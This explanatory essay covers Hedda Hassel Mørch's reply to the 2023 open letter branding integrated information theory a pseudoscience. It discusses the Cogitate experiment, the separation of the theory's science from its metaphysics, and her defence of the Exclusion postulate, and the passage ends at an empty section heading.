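# Hedda Hassel Mørch's answer to the charge that integrated information theory is pseudoscience

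## What did the 2023 letter accuse integrated information theory of?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the psychiatrist and neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Its central claim is that a system, whether a brain, a bacterium or a circuit board, is conscious if and only if it has more integrated information than any system that overlaps with it. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter titled "The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness as Pseudoscience" and posted it on PsyArXiv, an online repository for psychology papers not yet peer-reviewed.

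Hedda Hassel Mørch is a philosopher at the University of Inland Norway who wrote *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* (2023). She writes on IIT and on panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world. She rejects the letter's label of "pseudoscience" because she thinks that IIT combines a testable empirical claim with a metaphysical part, and that every theory of consciousness needs some metaphysics.

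### Integrated information theory

Tononi and his collaborators begin with claims about experience that they regard as beyond doubt, which they call axioms. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the current statement of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues give the example of someone who wakes from dreamless sleep and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. The experience exists, and it exists for the person who has it. It is this specific experience. It is also unified, so the person does not experience the left side of the room separately from the right. It has a definite border, which includes the scene in view and excludes the wall behind the person's head. Finally, it has structure, with the body on the bed and the bed in the room.

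From each axiom, Albantakis and colleagues infer a requirement on the physical system that has the experience. They call these requirements postulates, and all of them concern cause and effect. If an experience exists for itself, the system must have causal power over itself. If an experience is specific, the system's present state must single out a particular past and a particular future from the many it might have had. If an experience is one whole, the system's causal power must be more than the sum of what its parts could do separately. They call this reasoning "inference to a good explanation". It isn't strict deduction, so a critic can accept an axiom and still reject its postulate.

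Phi (Φ) is the theory's measure of how far a system's parts jointly constrain the system's own past and future states. A toy case shows the idea. Take two switches, each of which copies the other's position at every tick of a clock. If the first is now on and the second off, then one tick ago the first was off and the second on, and one tick from now the same will hold. The present state therefore rules out three of four possible pasts and three of four possible futures. Cut the wires between the switches and all of that information goes, because neither switch's position depends on its own history. The pair has phi. Now take two switches that simply hold their own positions. Their present state fixes past and future just as well, but cutting between them loses nothing, and the pair's phi is zero. The full calculation treats all states as equally likely beforehand and looks for the cut that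 does the least damage. (The current mathematics uses a small phi to pick out the conscious system and a capital one for how much consciousness it has; for the quarrel over the letter the single word will do.)

The measure has some explanatory value in neuroscience. In *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, her 2017 introduction for general readers, Mørch points to the cerebellum, which holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons but does not directly support consciousness. According to IIT, this is because cerebellar neurons have far fewer connections with one another than neurons in the cerebrum do, so the cerebellum has much information but little integration.

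A system with phi can be conscious only if it has more phi than any of its parts and any larger system it belongs to. This follows from the Exclusion postulate, which allows only the system with maximal phi in any set of overlapping systems to be conscious. Mørch concludes that a plant is probably not conscious, since each of its cells is likely to have more phi than the whole plant. The postulate is contentious even among people who like the rest of the theory. Albantakis and colleagues claim that when a system passes every test, its experience is identical to the structure of causes and effects within it, and every feature of how the experience feels should have a counterpart in that structure.

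Under the theory, any system with phi above zero is conscious, however low the value, as long as no overlapping system has more. The two copying switches would therefore have some faint experience if they weren't part of a more integrated system. As Mørch reads the theory, bacteria have a little consciousness, and particles probably do too, unless they belong to something like a brain. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, describe space and time as tiled with substrates of consciousness, nearly all of them with minimal content.

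A system also doesn't have to be doing anything to have phi. Phi depends on what the wiring allows and rules out, so a unit that is off still contributes because it might have been on. This leads to the theory's best-known embarrassment, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pressed in 2014. In a flat grid of inactive logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, phi grows without limit as one adds gates.

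### The rival theory and the joint experiment

Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed in Paris, starts from how the brain handles information. Most of what the senses take in never reaches awareness. According to GNWT, signals compete for access to a network of neurons with long-range connections, many of them in the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. The winning signal sets off a sudden surge of activity, called "ignition", and the network broadcasts the signal across the brain. "Consciousness is the global availability of information," Dehaene told an audience in 2023 (Zimmer, 2023). GNWT gives no reason to think that an idle grid of logic gates has experience, since the grid broadcasts nothing.

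In 2018 researchers met in Seattle to plan a direct test of the two theories, with support from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. They chose an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on predictions and tests. Dehaene represented GNWT. Tononi, Christof Koch and Melanie Boly represented IIT, and Liad Mudrik, Michael Pitts and Lucia Melloni led the project as neutral parties. The group called itself the Cogitate Consortium. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the rival predictions in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* in February 2023, four months before anyone outside the group saw the final results.

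The experiment had 256 participants. 120 lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched a stream of clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes and had to spot two targets. Each picture faced left, right or front and stayed up for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, half of the pictures were irrelevant to the task, which helped the researchers separate brain activity related to seeing from activity related to the task. They wanted to know where, and for how long, the brain carries the content of an experience that the participant plainly has. They did not compare seen pictures with unseen ones.

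IIT's supporters think that the system with maximal phi lies mainly in the posterior cortex, towards the back of the brain. They predicted that a computer could best decode the content of experience from activity there, and that adding prefrontal data would not help. They also expected this activity to last as long as the picture was shown, and areas within the posterior cortex to stay in synchrony throughout. GNWT's supporters expected to find the content in the prefrontal cortex as well. They predicted a short burst of activity there when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, with no activity in between, and brief synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas that specialise in faces or objects.

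The consortium presented its results on 23 June 2023 in a New York theatre, during the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. There was a band, and an audience of more than 600 or more than 800, depending on the report. Koch gave the philosopher David Chalmers wine to settle a 1998 bet he had lost, that science would find the neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. Snaprud, who was on stage for the settling of the bet, recalls in *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* (2024) that results in line with a theory's predictions appeared on the screen in green boxes and the others in red, and that IIT got the most green. Boly told the audience that the results, overall, confirmed IIT's predictions. Dehaene was "quite happy" too. Quanta Magazine's *What a contest of consciousness theories really proved* (2023) compared the announcement to a sporting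 result, with neither side the outright winner. The consortium submitted its paper to Nature only afterwards, so the press reported the results before the journal's referees had assessed them.

Nature published *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) on 30 April 2025. Its results are less favourable to both theories than the evening in New York was. Using data from implanted electrodes, a classifier could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy in the posterior cortex, for roughly as long as the picture lasted. In the prefrontal cortex it managed about 70%, and only for a fraction of a second. Both theories pass on these results. But the classifier could decode the direction a face was turned, which participants could certainly see, with about 95% accuracy from the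 posterior electrodes and not at all from the prefrontal ones. MEG gave 35% for the prefrontal areas, where guessing would give 33%, and even that small excess may have leaked in from the back of the brain. Adding prefrontal data to posterior data did not improve the decoding.

IIT's prediction about duration also held, though on little evidence. Of 657 posterior electrodes, 25 registered activity that lasted as long as the picture, and only 8 of the 53 that responded selectively to faces did so. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen. GNWT's prediction failed, since none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. Many of them responded when a picture appeared, so weak signals are unlikely to explain the missing second burst.

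Neither theory's predicted connections appeared on the measure both sides had agreed to. IIT's supporters had predicted sustained, high-frequency synchrony within the posterior cortex, but the synchrony found there lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at low frequencies. Ferrante and colleagues call this the most direct challenge to IIT, but grant that only 12 electrodes were in the relevant early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. A second, exploratory measure showed brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the visual areas, as GNWT predicts. The consortium gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

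### The letter

Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist then at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, refereed the Cogitate paper for Nature. According to Zimmer (2025), he gave it a negative review in July 2023, doubting that the project meaningfully tested the theories, and put the review online in August. He also began drafting a public protest. Megan Peters of the University of California, Irvine, who had sat in the New York theatre and disliked what she saw as a horse race, joined him, along with others. The letter lists its ten authors alphabetically, so the neuroscientist Stephen Fleming's name coming first does not mean that he led it. The 124 signatories, who included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, took the collective name IIT-Concerned.

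The letter was posted on 15 September, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, a reprint of Nature's news report, or on 16 September, according to Snaprud and The Conversation's *Nobody knows how consciousness works*. Mørch published an essay on the Brains Blog that same week, but it is not a reply to the letter. SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?*, a blog post written on 17 September 2023, places the essay before the letter.

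The signatories objected that the experiments had tested predictions with no logical tie to IIT's core ideas. Ferrante and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly and that they tested proposals about where in the brain the core is at work. A theorist could give up the claim about the posterior cortex and keep phi. They classed the decoding prediction as non-critical for IIT, because what an outside observer can read from a brain differs from what the brain does to itself, and they note that several other theories share the prediction. The synchrony prediction is harder to dismiss. It is more distinctive of IIT, and Ferrante and colleagues regard its failure as incompatible with the claim that a network's activity and connectivity together specify the experience. So the objection has force against the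 results that favoured IIT, but rather less against the failed synchrony prediction, which was the clearest result against the theory.

The signatories also complained that journalists had called IIT "leading" and "well-established", when in their view it had earned neither description. IIT is "leading" in the sense of being prominent, since a 2022 review counted 101 empirical studies involving it. Lau told Nature's reporter he suspected that noise in the popular media had forced academics to acknowledge the theory.

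"Well-established" is much harder to defend. Barrett and colleagues, who are on the whole sympathetic to IIT, point out that nobody has ever computed phi for a real physical system. Computing power is not the only obstacle. The formula requires that a system's present state alone determine the probabilities of its next state. Brains, as usually modelled, also depend on their earlier states, and the formula gives no definite output for such systems. Researchers have instead measured stand-ins for phi. The most successful is the perturbational complexity index, which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure how varied the brain's response is to a magnetic pulse. The index falls in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as one would expect from IIT and, arguably, from GNWT too.

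The letter's sharpest criticism is that, if IIT were true, inactive logic gates, organoids (small pieces of tissue grown from stem cells in a dish) and very early human fetuses would be conscious. IIT does imply this about the logic gates, and Barrett and colleagues dispute only that a high phi would make them richly conscious. An idle grid of gates never changes, so its experience would never change either, and by IIT's account of how space feels, that experience would amount to an empty expanse. It is less certain that IIT implies an early fetus is conscious. If a plant's cells can have more phi than the plant, an early fetus might likewise be a collection of faintly conscious cells with no experience of its own.

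An implication can also be odd without being untestable. Researchers can check a theory against people's reports of whether they were awake or dreaming, but a grid of gates gives no report and does nothing that would count as evidence either way. Albantakis and colleagues intend the theory to be tested in humans and then extended by inference to beings unlike us. The signatories would not accept success in humans as grounds for that extension. They wrote that the label of pseudoscience should apply until "the theory as a whole" was empirically testable.

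To meet this demanding standard, IIT would need a phi that researchers can calculate for real systems and some independent sign of consciousness in things that cannot speak or act, and it has neither. If the standard is applied strictly, though, GNWT may fail it too, since Ferrante and colleagues describe the core of each theory as difficult to test.

The signatories justified the word "pseudoscience" by what could happen if the public came to regard IIT as proven. In a passage that Medical Xpress (2023) quotes, they warned of effects on the care of coma patients, debates over AI sentience and its regulation, stem cell research, animal and organoid testing, and abortion. Some of these concerns already apply in practice, since clinicians have used the perturbational complexity index to assess brain-injured patients, although the index works whether or not IIT is true. Mørch explained in 2017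 that, according to IIT, conventional computer hardware has so little phi that a machine running on it would be at best negligibly conscious, however intelligent it became. A regulator who accepted IIT would therefore judge whether an AI was conscious by its hardware rather than its behaviour.

The signatories allowed that IIT may have intellectual merit. They invoked "a duty to protect the public from scientific misinformation", but they defined neither science nor pseudoscience, which leaves the charge less clear than the letter's title suggests. A few days later, Lau gave Nature's reporter a commonsense definition of pseudoscience as something with little scientific support that is presented as well established. That is a complaint about overselling, which more modest press releases would partly address. The letter itself set a different condition, that the whole theory be testable. Whether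 a theory meets that condition does not depend on how honestly its supporters present the evidence. In IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng's *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific?* (2025), the group rested its case on testability and argued that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle.

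## How does Mørch separate the theory's science from its metaphysics?

Mørch has defended IIT's standing twice. The longer defence, Mørch's *Is IIT empirically testable, and what does it say about the metaphysics of consciousness?* (2023), appeared on the Brains Blog on 13 September, at least two days before the letter. The shorter one is a direct answer to the letter, and she gave it as a talk in Oslo. The University of Oslo lists it among its science studies colloquia for 2024, and its argument appears in an abstract, the University of Oslo's *The Integrated Information Theory (IIT): Science, Pseudoscience, or Metaphysics?*

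The blog essay was a commentary on Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, who had opened a series of posts on 11 September. The June conference in New York inspired the series, according to the editors' announcement, Brains' *This Week*. In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, Birch argued that supporters of IIT and GNWT disagree mainly about metaphysics. He thinks that GNWT is materialist "to the bone", treating consciousness as wholly physical, while IIT revives idealism, the view that reality is at bottom mental. Brain scans can test conjectures made within either picture, but he called using them to choose between the pictures "a fantasy". Stephen Fleming, who would soon co-write the letter, had raised the same problem on 9 September in a post excerpted in FORRT's *IIT vs. GNWT and the meaning of evidence in consciousness science* (2023).

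### The correlational claim

Mørch largely agrees with Birch, but she thinks one part of IIT, the correlational claim, is both testable and essential to the theory. The claim is that phenomenal consciousness (having an experience of any kind) goes together with maximal phi. It does not explain why they go together. To explain that, IIT's supporters rely on the metaphysical part of the theory: the axioms, the reasoning from the axioms to physical requirements, and the doctrine that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects.

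Mørch made this division before the letter was published, so she didn't invent it to defend the theory against the letter. In *Is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness Compatible with Russellian Panpsychism?*, Mørch (2018) described the correlational claim as testable and the case for the rest as mainly philosophical and somewhat contentious.

Unlike the prediction about the posterior cortex, the link between consciousness and maximal phi is essential to IIT, so a test of that link would be a test of the theory.

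In the 2018 paper, Mørch explains that IIT predicts which changes to a brain will abolish consciousness, namely those that push the phi of the conscious region below the phi of its own parts. If neurons stopped constraining one another, the person should lose consciousness even if the neurons kept firing as vigorously as before. Deep sleep and epileptic seizures seem to fit, since neural activity stays high or even rises while integration falls, but neuroscientists already knew these facts. The prediction could be shown to be false, though Mørch accepts that nobody has yet established whether the phi of a sleeping or anaesthetised region really drops below that of its parts.

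### Three obstacles to testing

Mørch describes three obstacles, which she regards as largely methodological. Researchers need signs of consciousness that don't presuppose any of the theories under test, and people's reports may not be enough to settle the decisive disputes. Phi is difficult to calculate and measure. And the theories can differ on what consciousness itself involves, so their supporters interpret the same evidence in opposite ways.

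Mørch's example of this last problem is experience without access, where access means that the content of an experience is available for report and reasoning. Suppose a woman absorbed in a novel doesn't notice a refrigerator humming in the next room. Suppose also that researchers could follow everything in her brain, and found that the sound was affecting the system with maximal phi but that no signal about it reached the global workspace. A supporter of IIT can say that she experienced the hum without having access to it, while a supporter of GNWT will say that she didn't experience it, because on that theory there is no experience without access.

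Asking her won't settle whether she experienced the hum. If the researchers ask while the refrigerator is running, the question draws her attention to the hum and gives her access to it. If they ask afterwards and she says she heard nothing, GNWT's supporters will take this as evidence that she had no experience of the hum, and IIT's supporters only as evidence that she had no access to it.

Mørch thinks these obstacles are serious but "not clearly impossible to overcome". She seems right that the difficulty about access is limited. Researchers can set aside cases like the unnoticed refrigerator and compare the theories in cases where both sides agree that the person is conscious of something, as the Cogitate team did.

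Mørch is too generous about phi. The formula doesn't yet work for brains as neuroscientists usually model them, so the correlational claim has no exact meaning for a brain until someone fixes the mathematics.

### Can a correlation explain anything?

Birch replied in *Consciousness and the Overton window of science, Part IV* that the part of the theory Mørch had isolated was too thin to compete with other theories. He distinguished "full IIT", which includes the metaphysics, from "correlational IIT", and remarked that few theories had received "so many compassionate attempts" to free them from their own commitments.

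Birch's argument starts from a future in which everyone agrees that consciousness depends on the posterior cortex. There would still be several accounts of what makes that region special, including phi, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's proposal that signals must loop back to earlier stages of perception (recurrent processing), and the philosopher Ned Block's view that ties consciousness to a fragile form of short-term memory. He doubts that further correlations would decide between them. Scientists would have to ask which theory best explains the facts, as they do elsewhere, and correlational IIT would be bound to lose because it posits a correlation without explaining it.

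Full IIT offers an explanation, but Birch thinks most neuroscientists would hardly recognise it as one, because they expect an explanation to show how a mechanism performs a function. Someone who already believes minds are the basic constituents of reality will expect something else, so each side would judge the other's explanation by a standard the other rejects.

The objection is a good one against anyone who stops at the correlation, but Mørch doesn't. She thinks the correlation could hold because consciousness is identical to a physical property, as materialists believe, because a law of nature connects the physical with the mental, as dualists believe, or because some form of panpsychism is true. A materialist who accepted the correlation could explain it as materialists explain any other. But Birch's argument does show that this explanation would not favour phi, since a materialist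 could say the same about recurrent processing.

Larissa Albantakis, one of IIT's leading theorists, gave Birch a different answer in the comments under his post. She said that IIT is first of all a scientific theory and already explains things at the physical level. It predicts when a set of neurons will support consciousness. It also requires the structure of causes and effects among those neurons to match the experience, "leaving nothing unaccounted for". Researchers can compare these explanations with GNWT's without settling what ultimately exists.

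Birch asked whether these were really mechanisms, given that IIT's supporters reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Albantakis replied that IIT describes what each unit does to the other units in the system, not what the system as a whole does with its inputs and outputs. Her example was the experience of space. Work by Andrew Haun and Tononi in 2019 suggests that only a grid-like network could have the causal structure this experience requires, and neuroscientists can investigate that claim about anatomy.

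This is a better answer than the correlation alone provides, but it relies on more of the theory. Mørch's correlational claim is about which systems are conscious. Albantakis adds a claim about what their experiences are like, and the reason to expect a grid comes from IIT's analysis of how space feels. Mørch notes that one might think the derivation from the axioms is essential evidence for the empirical part. If so, anyone who discards the metaphysics also loses some of the reasons to believe the correlation, and there are few others to replace them as long as phi cannot be measured.

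### Do neurons exist?

Birch's evidence that IIT is idealist includes a 2023 preprint on free will by Tononi, Albantakis and three colleagues. They write that because a conscious person exists as a single large entity, "the neurons of my complex cannot also exist", a claim that may leave neuroscientists unsure what there is to study.

Mørch reads this as a claim about parts and wholes. IIT's supporters hold that to exist is to have causal power, and that a conscious system excludes its own parts from having causal power of their own. The parts therefore don't exist in the full sense, but the system does, and it is still physical. She compares this to the view of some philosophers that there are no tables, only particles arranged in the shape of a table. Those philosophers still expect the particles to hold up their dinner. IIT instead treats the whole as real and the parts as unreal, and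 Mørch admits that a physical system without physical parts is "quite a mysterious view".

Her reading makes the claim less alarming, but it doesn't fit everything in the preprint. Tononi and his colleagues also write that what exists is "not a substrate as such", where the substrate is the physical system that Mørch wants to keep. Birch takes them to mean that a brain is how one conscious being appears to another. He compares their view to that of the seventeenth-century philosopher Leibniz, who held that reality consists of minds, except that in IIT, unlike in Leibniz's theory, the minds affect one another.

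Albantakis's comment partly supports both philosophers. She wrote that the physical in IIT is "purely operational", which sounds like Birch's reading. But she added that the physical works by the same rules whether one accepts IIT's account of reality or the materialist's. If that is right, an experimenter can ignore the dispute, as Mørch's division requires.

### The conflict with Russellian panpsychism

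Mørch finds Russellian panpsychism, named after Bertrand Russell, the most natural metaphysics for IIT. Physics describes what matter does, for example that electrons repel each other, but not what matter is in itself. Our own experience is the only thing whose inner nature we seem to know, so Russellian panpsychists suppose that experience is the inner nature of matter in general. This view is attractive because nobody then has to explain how experience arises from wholly unconscious matter, or how a non-physical mind could move a physical body.

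The view has a well-known difficulty, the combination problem. It must explain how the tiny experiences of the particles in a brain add up to one person's experience of a room. Mørch thought IIT could help, because maximal phi would mark the point at which a larger mind replaces the smaller ones. In her 2018 paper, though, she found that the two views contradict each other as they stand.

The trouble comes from the scale at which IIT measures a system. One can describe a brain as particles changing over nanoseconds or as neurons changing over milliseconds, and IIT uses whichever description gives the most phi. If that is the neuron description, anything on a smaller scale makes no difference to the experience. If surgeons replaced every neuron with a silicon device that interacted with the others in the same way, the person's experience would not change.

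A Russellian panpsychist can't accept this. On that view, a thing's inner nature is experience, and how the thing is disposed to behave depends on that nature together with the laws of nature. Two things with the same experience, under the same laws, must therefore behave alike in every respect. But silicon and carbon contain different numbers of particles and react differently at small scales. The Exclusion postulate rules out explaining this by saying that the atoms have different experiences of their own, beneath the experience that the two brains share.

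Mørch offers two ways to amend IIT. The first is to let conscious systems overlap if they exist at different scales, so that the atoms keep their own experiences. Her worry is that a patch of green that looks perfectly uniform to a person might then consist of tiny experiences of blue and yellow, which would make it both uniform and not uniform. The second is to say that small-scale physical differences change the quality of an experience but not its structure. To the person with a silicon brain, tomatoes and grass would have colours that nobody else can imagine, but they would differ from each other as much as red and green do. She leans towards the second amendment, but grants that the link between fine physical structure and the quality of a colour remains mysterious.

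Birch says that this paper convinced him for a time that Russellian panpsychism was the best interpretation of IIT. He began to doubt it when he saw how firmly Tononi and his colleagues rejected the idea that consciousness emerges from anything. In 2023 he asked Tononi, who confirmed that IIT was not Russellian panpsychism. This is evidence against Mørch's suggestion as an account of what IIT's founder believes. It weakens her case for testability less, because that case requires only that the correlation be compatible with more than one metaphysics. She had also acknowledged some tension between IIT and Russellian panpsychism.

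### What are IIT's "panpsychist commitments"?

The signatories mentioned IIT's "panpsychist commitments" when they demanded that the whole theory be testable. If they meant Russellian panpsychism, they were wrong, since IIT as it stands is inconsistent with it. Philip Goff, a philosopher who defends Russellian panpsychism, similarly writes in The Conversation's *Consciousness: why a leading theory has been branded pseudoscience* that IIT comes close to a kind of panpsychism but differs in big ways from the Russellian kind.

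IIT does have simpler panpsychist implications. In her 2018 paper, Mørch defines panpsychism broadly enough that a table fits the view if it consists of conscious particles, even if the table has no experience of its own. Under IIT, if even simple matter has a little phi, everything is conscious, has conscious parts, or is part of something conscious. She thinks IIT strongly suggests this but doesn't strictly entail it, because phi applies to systems with separate elements, whereas modern physics describes particles as disturbances in continuous fields.

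These implications come from the correlational claim, so setting the metaphysics aside doesn't remove them. A materialist who accepts that all and only systems with maximal phi are conscious must also accept that particles are faintly conscious and that Aaronson's idle grid of logic gates is conscious. Birch avoids this by defining correlational IIT as a claim about brain regions. That version is easier to test and has no panpsychist implications, but it is much narrower than IIT. Mørch's division therefore only partly answers the signatories. They objected to claims about things that can't report their experiences, and those claims belong to the part of the theory she calls empirical.

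### Must every theory include metaphysics?

In the Oslo abstract, Mørch concedes that IIT is "clearly not a purely scientific theory". She argues that the non-scientific part is philosophy, and that this doesn't make IIT pseudoscience. The distinction is reasonable, because philosophers defend claims about what exists by argument, and people don't generally call materialism pseudoscience just because no experiment could refute it. But presenting a philosophical claim as an experimental finding would be misleading, and Mørch's defence doesn't justify doing so.

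More broadly, Mørch claims that other theories of consciousness, including GNWT, have a philosophical part and must have one because of "the nature of [their] subject matter". The abstract gives no further argument for this, but her blog essay suggests one. An experiment can show at most that people report experiences when information spreads across the brain. A dualist could accept every such result and add that a law of nature connects the spread of information with experience. So when Dehaene says that consciousness simply is the global availability of information, he takes a philosophical position that the results don't settle.

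In *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part 1*, Birch shows how materialists can use GNWT to explain away many people's feeling that no account of the brain could explain why experience feels like anything. A person can use a kind of inner pointing to form a concept of the signals that enter the workspace, without any idea of the mechanism. The signals will then seem quite unlike anything in a neuroscience textbook, even if they are only brain activity. This is an ingenious argument for materialism, but it is not a prediction about what a scanner will show.

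A correlation alone doesn't explain what consciousness is, so a scientist who wants a full theory has to add something that the data don't provide. This point, from Birch's objection, helps resolve an apparent tension in Mørch's position by explaining why she can separate a purely empirical claim from IIT without that claim being a purely empirical theory. Even the correlation depends partly on philosophy, as the refrigerator example shows, because researchers must decide whether experience without access is possible before they can count the evidence.

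If she is right, no theory of consciousness could meet the signatories' demand that "the theory as a whole" be testable. They could reply that theories still differ in how much untestable material they contain and what role it plays. Most neuroscientists share the materialism of GNWT's supporters, and one could drop it without changing the workspace. IIT's supporters, however, derive the requirements behind phi from the axioms. Mørch accepts much of this. In the blog essay, she agrees with Birch that major parts of IIT are metaphysical and untestable and that this sets it apart from other theories, adding only that materialism is metaphysics too.

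Birch didn't want his criticism to drive IIT out of science. He warned against creating a "reputation trap", a subject that young researchers avoid for fear of what their colleagues will think. He also said that the field would have to live with metaphysical disagreements that evidence can't resolve.

In Oslo, Mørch acknowledged that a critic could accept everything she said about metaphysics in general and still find IIT's metaphysics unusually implausible or poorly grounded. She argued that IIT is no worse off than its rivals, using the Exclusion postulate, one of the theory's most controversial parts, as her example.

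## Can the theory's rule against overlapping minds be defended?

Mørch chose a hard case in the Exclusion postulate, because several critics who accept that the rest of IIT may be right think its supporters should drop this part. In the University of Oslo abstract, she promises a new basis for the postulate and an argument that IIT's rivals have no firmer basis for accepting or rejecting it.

Mørch sets out the new basis in full in *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap* (2025), which was a draft under review in June 2025. She had already spoken on "A new defense of the exclusion postulate" at a November 2024 workshop where Tononi gave the introductory lectures (PhilEvents, *Integrated Information Theory and the First-Person Perspective*, 2024).

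Two minds overlap, in her sense, if they share some but not all of the very same experiences at the same moment. One subject might experience a colour, a smell and an emotion, while another shares the experiences of the colour and smell but not the emotion. Two people eating the same soup don't overlap in this way just by tasting it, because their experiences of the taste are similar but separate.

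Without Exclusion, IIT would imply vast overlap between conscious systems, because any phi above zero would be enough for consciousness. The conscious region of a person's brain would contain smaller conscious regions, conscious neurons and conscious molecules. It would also belong to a conscious body, a conscious society and even a conscious galaxy. According to *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018), a history of the theory, versions before 2014 allowed conscious systems to overlap partly or wholly.

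### The official defence

IIT's supporters derive the rule from the axiom that every experience has a definite border. Mørch is willing to defend the axiom, even though experience might seem to be indefinite at times. For example, someone who glances at a speckled hen doesn't seem to see exactly 150 specks, or exactly 151. Mørch answers that the person is definitely having an experience of an indefinite number of specks.

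Mørch rejects the step from the axiom to the postulate, a gap that Chalmers noticed before her. A system and one of its parts can both have definite borders, as Norway and each of its counties do.

Tononi and Koch also appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one shouldn't posit more things than necessary. In *Consciousness* (2014), they argue that if elements A, B and C form a conscious system, then AB, AC and BC can't be conscious as well, because that would count the same causal difference several times. Mørch replies that parts aren't extra things on top of the whole. In *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, the philosopher James Blackmon (2021) similarly argues that refusing to acknowledge the left and right halves of a cake doesn't reduce how much of it one eats. The worry about double counting seems to fail for the same reason, since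 saying that a team lifted a piano and that its members lifted it doesn't imply that it was lifted twice.

In the current version of IIT, Albantakis and colleagues also invoke a "principle of maximal existence", which says that among overlapping sets of units, only the one with the most phi exists. This implies the rule against overlapping minds, but a critic who thinks that wholes and parts can exist together has no reason to accept the principle.

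### Mørch's argument

Mørch instead starts from the observation that a person can experience a tomato, a radio and a sore back all at once, as parts of a single field of experience. She calls this relation unity. It does not require the parts to be alike, as visual experiences are, or to be features of one thing, as a tomato's redness and roundness are. As far as she can tell, no part of her experience has a border like the one that separates her whole experience from other people's.

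Whether this holds for every possible mind depends on what a subject is. David Hume is usually credited with the view that a subject is only a bundle of experiences, with no further thing that has them. Mørch argues that the experiences in such a bundle must be unified with each other and not with any others. If they were also unified with a further experience, the subject would be the larger bundle that includes it.

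Let A be the sight of the tomato, B the sound of the radio and C the sore back. If ABC is a subject, then A and B are unified with C. If AB is also a subject in its own right, then A and B are not unified with C. These can't both be true, so ABC and AB can't both be subjects. The same reasoning applies to any two subjects that share some of their experiences.

Gregory Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, had already used this contradiction against cosmopsychism, the view that the universe has a single mind that includes human minds as parts. Mørch adds replies to objections and discusses the main alternative to the bundle view.

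That alternative, associated with Descartes, is that a subject is a separate thing that has or contains experiences. Subjects could then overlap without contradiction, because two of them could have the same experience. Neither would notice the other, since access to an experience isn't access to whoever else is having it. Mørch's case against overlap is weaker here, because her points make overlap unnecessary but not impossible. She points out that nobody finds such a subject when they look inward, and that the relation between experiences can explain the unity of experience, which Kant thought required such a subject. She adds that even someone who believes in separate subjects has no need to give any experience a second owner.

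### Objections to the argument

One could escape the contradiction by supposing two kinds of unity, one joining A, B and C and another joining only A and B. Mørch answers that people know of only one kind and can't imagine what a second would be like. If the second were exactly like the first, it would be the unity that A and B already have as parts of ABC.

Miller's own solution is that experiences are unified for a particular subject. In his example, a person has experiences 17, 18 and 19 of a cosmic mind that also has experience 99. All four are unified for the cosmic mind, but 19 and 99 are not unified for the person, who doesn't have 99. This removes the contradiction, but Mørch objects that it treats subjects as distinct from their experiences. She seems right, because if a subject is just a bundle of experiences, one can't use the subject to decide which experiences belong in the bundle.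 Miller himself suspected that philosophers who identify subjects with experiences could not use his solution.

Luke Roelofs, a philosopher who argues that overlapping subjects can be unified with each other, drops the second condition. Any set of experiences unified with each other is then a subject, whatever else they are unified with. In *Combining Minds*, Roelofs argues that a weaker form of exclusivity can keep experience private while letting a composite mind share the experiences of its parts. Without the second condition, however, there would be a great many subjects. A person's visual experiences would make up one, the same experiences minus a single point another, and hunger together with the sound of the radio a third. Mørch concedes that she can't just call this absurd, since the dispute is about whether minds overlap. Roelofs thinks that most of these would be subjects only in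 a minimal sense, without the coherent psychology of a person.

Mørch replies that she cannot conceive of a set of experiences meeting both conditions without there being a subject who has them. But she can easily conceive of her visual experiences not making up a subject of their own, although they are unified with each other. She concludes that unity alone isn't enough for a subject and that the definition with both conditions is the right one.

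The argument is weakest in its claim of a contradiction, which arises only if a subject must have no unity with anything outside it. Mørch grants that she might be able to imagine her visual experiences as a subject of their own without clear contradiction, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Many materialists would also deny that what people can conceive is a good guide to what consciousness is.

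Mørch's argument has another gap, because it rules out only shared experiences, while exclusion is a rule about physical systems. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins joined at the head and brain, and Tatiana can see the input from both of Krista's eyes. Since Mørch thinks they can't share an experience, she proposes that each twin has her own copy. But if copies are possible, a brain region and a smaller region inside it might each have its own copy too. A materialist would find this hard to believe, because the same activity in the same neurons would have to be two experiences, but a dualist could accept it, since one set of neurons might produce two minds. To defend exclusion, Mørch therefore needs a premise that rules out copies in nested regions.

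### A workspace minus one neuron

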